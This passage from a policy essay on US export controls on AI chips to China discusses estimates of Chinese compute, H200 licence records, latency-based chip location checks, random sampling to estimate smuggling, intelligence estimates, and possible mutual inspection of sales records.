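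IFP's estimate of Chinese production now looks low. IFP counts five Ascend 910Cs as one B300, so the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 would be about 230,000 B300-equivalents. That would cut the 31-fold advantage to about 23-fold but would not change the comparison between a ban and sales.

The argument for sales is stronger when the chip is weak and buyers could easily smuggle in replacements. The H20 was weak by rated speed, though not for inference. The H200 falls between the H20 and the B30A. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), cites an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let China buy just under a million H200s. That would raise China's end-of-2025 capacity by about half.

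Washington also can't keep the sales going alone. In October 2025, IFP expected China's restrictions on Nvidia imports to be short-lived or limited because Chinese companies needed the chips. A year later, Beijing was still holding back large H200 shipments. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips and told companies to buy foreign chips only when strictly necessary.

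Attempts to learn more from each sale can make this problem worse, because China is less likely to permit sales that reveal more. American conditions for the H200 required buyers to reveal their customers, which Triolo thought Beijing was unlikely to allow. Tang and Tran argue that monitoring in general raises security concerns in the buyer's country and gives companies there a reason to rely on domestic chips.

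### Licence files and location checks

Licence files contain much better information than Nvidia's accounts. An H200 exporter must document the final users, disclose anyone who will use the chips remotely, and certify that total shipments to China stay below half of equivalent shipments to American users. In principle, the government can know how many H200s were licensed and who bought them without estimating a price.

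But these files are created only when someone wants to export a chip, so there will be no new ones if sales stop. They also describe what the buyer promised. Tang and Tran consider it very difficult to verify how Chinese companies use the chips after delivery, because buyers can redirect them and shell companies can hide the real user. The remote-access rule of November 2026 will create new records about data centres outside China, but those records won't show how many chips are inside China.

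Location checks could show roughly where a chip is after it has been sold. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Tang and Tran report that early versions can place a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not whether it is in Hong Kong or just across the border in Shenzhen.

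Nvidia has written software that can indicate which country a chip is in. When Tang and Tran described it in February 2026, it appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, so it would miss the older chips already in China. The proposed Chip Security Act would require stronger tracking of advanced AI chips and reports from companies that suspect misuse. As of mid-2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the bill, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, but it had not become law.

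Tang and Tran see location checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate. They could also help with the weakest number in the smuggling estimates, the detection rate, if officials checked a random sample. Suppose that buyers in South-East Asia hold two million Blackwells, officials check 1,000 at random, and 50 turn out to be in China:

- Share in China: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%, with a 90% interval of about 3.9% to 6.1%
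- Chips in China: 77,000 to 123,000

The top of that interval is only 1.6 times the bottom, compared with 5.5 times for Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. In practice the result would be less clear, because a chip that doesn't respond may be broken, disconnected or still in its box, and smugglers would try to fake the response. Even so, such a sample would reduce the uncertainty about smuggling far more than renewed H20 sales would, and it wouldn't give China any chips.

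### Intelligence work and agreed inspection

With less commercial data, governments will depend more on their intelligence agencies. Tang and Tran ask whether those agencies are now best placed within the American government to support enforcement, since the work increasingly involves piecing together evidence about shipments, cloud use and middlemen, along with signals from the chips. An agency can look for Huawei's real production figures, which no outside analyst can obtain. But outsiders can't check a secret estimate, and the bomber and missile gaps show how wrong such estimates can be when analysts have few physical counts.

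Some new evidence doesn't depend on sales data or secret information. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. This method may reveal the type of chip, but not how many the developer used, who owned them or which country they were in. Developers can also avoid the test by keeping their weights private. Satellite images can show the size of a site, but seldom the type of chip.

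The two governments could also agree to inspect each other's sales records. Inspectors with access to Huawei's deliveries could replace the conflicting outside estimates of its output with a single audited number. China's tax records might also help track smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware points out that Chinese dealers can trade them freely as long as they pay taxes, so Chinese officials may already have a better record of that trade than U.S. officials do.

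China would have little reason to agree to share chip sales records. The records would identify companies that had bought banned chips, and the United States could use them to close those companies' supply routes. The United States also has little to offer in return, because Nvidia already publishes its revenue and outsiders can estimate American capacity fairly well. CSIS expects Beijing to treat secrecy as an advantage for the weaker side. It suggests that China's official target of 300 exaflops for a national computing network by 2025 may have been a deliberate distraction.

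Inspectors would also have to check that the records were complete. A company could hide a second set of accounts, so inspectors would need to compare chip deliveries with wafer starts, memory purchases and machines in data centres. Chips bought before the agreement would be hardest to find. Inspectors who started in 2027 could measure new production accurately and still be no more certain about the estimated 660,000 H100e of chips smuggled by the end of 2025.
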